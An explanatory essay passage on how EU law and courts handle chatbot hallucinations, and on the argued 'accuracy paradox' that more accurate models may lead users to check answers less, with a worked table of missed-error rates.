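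Chatbots fit this scheme badly because they state guesses as facts. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint because ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI responded that it could not correct the date and could only block it in a way that would also affect other information about the person. Li and colleagues explain that a right to correction assumes a particular record to correct, but a model produces a new answer each time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it is unclear which of them a company would be supposed to correct.

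Some regulators nevertheless treat the accuracy duty as a tool against hallucination. Li and colleagues cite guidance from Sweden's data protection authority that links the duty to hallucination and recommends looking up documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. These measures are sensible, but Li and colleagues argue that the GDPR may lead developers to focus on false statements of fact and neglect output that misleads without being false.

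The EU's AI Act uses "accuracy" in a sense closer to the engineering one. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", and providers must state in the instructions what level they achieved and how they measured it. This works well enough for a classifier, since a company whose software screens job applicants can report how often the software rejects a qualified person. But the article doesn't specify a measure for free text, so a provider could presumably declare a score on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't measure how often the system invents details.

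General-purpose models fall under Article 15 only when they are part of a high-risk system. Li and colleagues object that most everyday uses of a chatbot therefore have no accuracy requirement. They overstate the gap somewhat, because their examples include evaluating CVs, and the Act classifies software for evaluating job candidates as high-risk. Their objection is stronger for health questions people ask an ordinary chatbot. They also criticize the code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers dangers such as cybercrime and chemical weapons but omits hallucination from its list of systemic risks.

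A third EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online services that moderate content with software to publish indicators of the software's accuracy and possible rate of error. Deciding whether to remove or keep a post is a classification task, so the usual measures for classifiers are appropriate here.

### Rulings on false statements

Courts usually judge one statement at a time, so a company's average error rate has played only a small part in the cases so far. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision did not depend on how often the chatbot was right.

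OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. The judge found that the journalist had not believed the statement, and that a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. The judge also found no negligence, taking into account OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors. Measurements of hallucination could matter in deciding negligence, since they are evidence of how careful a company has been.

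German courts have been stricter. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order against xAI after its chatbot Grok generated a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Voss reports that in May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The court treated a summary as Google's "own statement" rather than as a search result, which removed a protection search engines have long relied on. It is not yet clear how widely other courts will follow.

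These rulings don't settle how much a warning protects a company. Li and colleagues dismiss notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as liability shields that do little to help users judge an answer. The Georgia case supports the claim that they shield companies from liability, since the warnings helped OpenAI win.

### Whether accuracy can make errors more harmful

Li and colleagues' main argument is that as a model's measured accuracy rises, users begin to assume that each answer is right and check fewer of them, so the remaining errors do more damage. They call this the accuracy paradox. They suggest that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would be a serious problem in law or medicine, where users would struggle to tell which answers were false. They object to using accuracy as the main safeguard, but not to improving it.

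Simple arithmetic shows when this could happen. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, and *v* the share that users check carefully enough to catch an error. If users check right and wrong answers equally often, the share of answers that contain an error nobody catches is

missed errors = e · (1 − v)

| | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Missed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 10% | 60% | 4% |
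| Better model, same checking | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Better model, much less checking | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Much better model, no checking | 3% | 0% | 3% |

The third row shows the paradox, in which the model makes half as many errors but the user misses more of them than before. The fourth row shows a limit that Li and colleagues don't discuss. Once the error rate falls below 4%, the old model's rate of missed errors, the user misses fewer errors than before even without checking anything. Total harm could still rise if people used the better model for many more tasks, or for more dangerous ones. But less checking also saves time, which is a large part of why people use such a tool.

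The evidence for the argument is suggestive. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on advice when they knew it came from an AI system. They also cite a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Neither study tested the same system at several levels of accuracy, so they support the claim that people trust AI too much, but not the claim that better accuracy makes this worse. The persuasion research that Li and colleagues describe doesn't support the second claim either, because it shows that tone and tailored arguments can change people's minds, which could happen at any level of accuracy.

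Older work on automation comes closer to a direct test. In 2007 Bailey and Scerbo reported that people supervising simulated flight systems were worse at noticing failures when the automation was more reliable. Flight systems differ from chatbots, but Li and colleagues propose the same mechanism, in which someone who rarely finds an error has little reason to keep looking for one.

There is also evidence that people adjust their trust. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found in 2019 that telling people a classifier was more accurate made them follow it more often, but that the effect of the stated figure depended on how well they then saw it perform. This supports the first step of the paradox and weakens the second. The finding may apply less to fabricated text, because participants learned whether each prediction was right, whereas a chatbot's user often never finds out. Axios' *AI is still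 getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) similarly notes that accuracy has improved but that polished answers still encourage people to assume they are correct.

Voss cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Models improved over that year, so the increase is consistent with lawyers checking citations less. It is equally consistent with more lawyers using AI, or with judges and opponents getting better at spotting false citations. Nobody can tell whether the share of AI-drafted documents with fabricated citations rose or fell without knowing how many documents lawyers drafted with AI each year.

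Li and colleagues recommend that models communicate their confidence and decline to answer when they should. This would address the problem more directly than a better average, because users could see which answers to check. If the old model in the table flagged 10% of its answers and those included 80% of its errors, a user who checked only the flagged answers would miss errors in 2% of all answers. The user would miss half as many errors as before and check a sixth as many answers.
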